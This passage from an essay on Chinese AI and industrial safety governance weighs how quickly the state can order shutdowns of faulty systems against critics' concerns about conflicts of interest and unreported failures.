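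*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analysed which terms appear close together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. Assessment and certification were central in the EU texts, while generated content and labelling were central in the Chinese ones. This is consistent with China having detailed rules for chatbots but general rules for machines. However, a study of AI policy can't measure how much protection older safety laws provide.

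### Can the state correct its own systems?

Supporters of the Chinese system can point to how quickly the state can act. If the National Energy Administration found a dangerous fault in a voltage controller that 20 provincial grid companies use, it could tell State Grid's head office to switch off all the controllers. In a country with 20 private grid companies, a regulator might have to issue 20 orders and face several lawsuits. Chinese safety inspectors can also order any company to stop using dangerous equipment, and can have its electricity cut off if it refuses and there is a real danger of an accident.

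Some evidence suggests that this works. After the Wuhan robotaxi outage, the central government reportedly froze new permits nationwide within a month. In 2019, an explosion at a private chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu, killed 78 people. Central government investigators published a report that blamed local officials as well as the company, which shows that the state can investigate its own supervisors in public, at least after a disaster.

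The foreign ministry argues that China gives development and security equal weight, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 puts it slightly differently, describing innovation as the "first priority" and risk prevention as the starting point and the goal.

Critics see a conflict of interest, because the same government promotes, owns and inspects many of these systems. The power to switch off 20 controllers does not help if the first company to notice the fault does not report it, to avoid embarrassing the officials who backed the project. Even when officials act, as they did after Wuhan, outsiders can rarely tell whether engineers fixed the cause.

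Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that laws, ethical principles and governance often lag behind AI in practice, and called for a better platform to supervise AI safety, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.

Tran looked for cases where someone raised a problem, an authority responded and the system changed. The Chinese sources documented plans for deployment and coordination more fully than such corrections. This supports the critics' point about public reporting but does not prove that corrections are rare. Tran used 72 selected references, most of them in English, and warned that missing evidence does not settle the question. He also found few complete records of correction in the United States and France.

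The law requires a published report on fatal accidents and a later check on the changes, so the supporters have the better case there. The critics have the stronger case on failures that hurt nobody, which companies may not have to report and may sometimes investigate themselves. The government could extend the procedure for fatal accidents to serious AI failures without casualties, starting with state-owned grid companies. Their reports would show how quickly the state corrects faults and how quickly it can order a shutdown.
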